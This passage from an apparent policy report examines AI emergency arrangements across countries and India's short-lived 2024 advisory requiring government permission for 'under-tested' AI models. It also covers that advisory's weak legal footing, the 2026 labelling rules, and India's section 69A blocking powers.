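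Many countries besides China have weak arrangements for AI emergencies. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report by the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. It found that fewer than 30 per cent had fairly stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. It also found clear gaps in emergency response and in reviewing incidents afterwards.

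### India's two-week permission requirement

India tried to require government permission for AI models through an advisory rather than a new law or regulation. In February 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot angered the government with its answer to a question about whether Prime Minister Narendra Modi was a fascist. On 1 March, the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms to get its explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or "unreliable" AI models to Indian users. Platforms also had to label such models as possibly unreliable and report back to the ministry within 15 days.

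The advisory did not explain how to apply, how officials would test a model or when they would reply. It also did not define an unreliable model, although every chatbot makes mistakes. After protests from start-ups and investors, the deputy IT minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said on social media that the requirement applied only to large platforms, but the text contained no such exemption. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with a new one that kept the warnings to users but no longer required permission.

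The permission requirement probably had little legal force. The ministry relied on India's Information Technology Act and the rules made under it, which protect online platforms from liability for what their users post if the platforms take reasonable care. It could have argued that a platform that ignored the advisory had not taken reasonable care and should lose that protection. But neither the Act nor the rules required permission to release an AI model, and an advisory cannot create a new legal duty. It is also unclear whether the protection covers a chatbot's answers, since the company's own model generates them. If it does not, the company had no protection to lose for those answers and little legal reason to obey.

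No court ruled on the advisory, and it did not last long enough to show how companies would have behaved. A large platform might well have asked for permission anyway, because it needs the ministry's goodwill on many other matters.

India can act with more legal security by amending the rules themselves. The ministry published draft rules on labelling AI-made content in October 2025, took comments, and issued the final version on 10 February 2026. The rules took effect ten days later, about four months after the draft. The government has to lay such rules before Parliament, which can change or cancel them. Even amended rules would be a doubtful legal basis for compulsory testing, because the Act was written for online services and does not clearly let ministers license AI models.

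Section 69A of the Act lets the government block online services to protect national security or public order, and in an emergency it can do so before hearing from the company. It used section 69A to block TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps on 29 June 2020, two weeks after a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers. The government could block a dangerous chatbot in the same way, and a company might agree to tests to have the block lifted. But it could not easily stop Indians from running an open model they had already downloaded.
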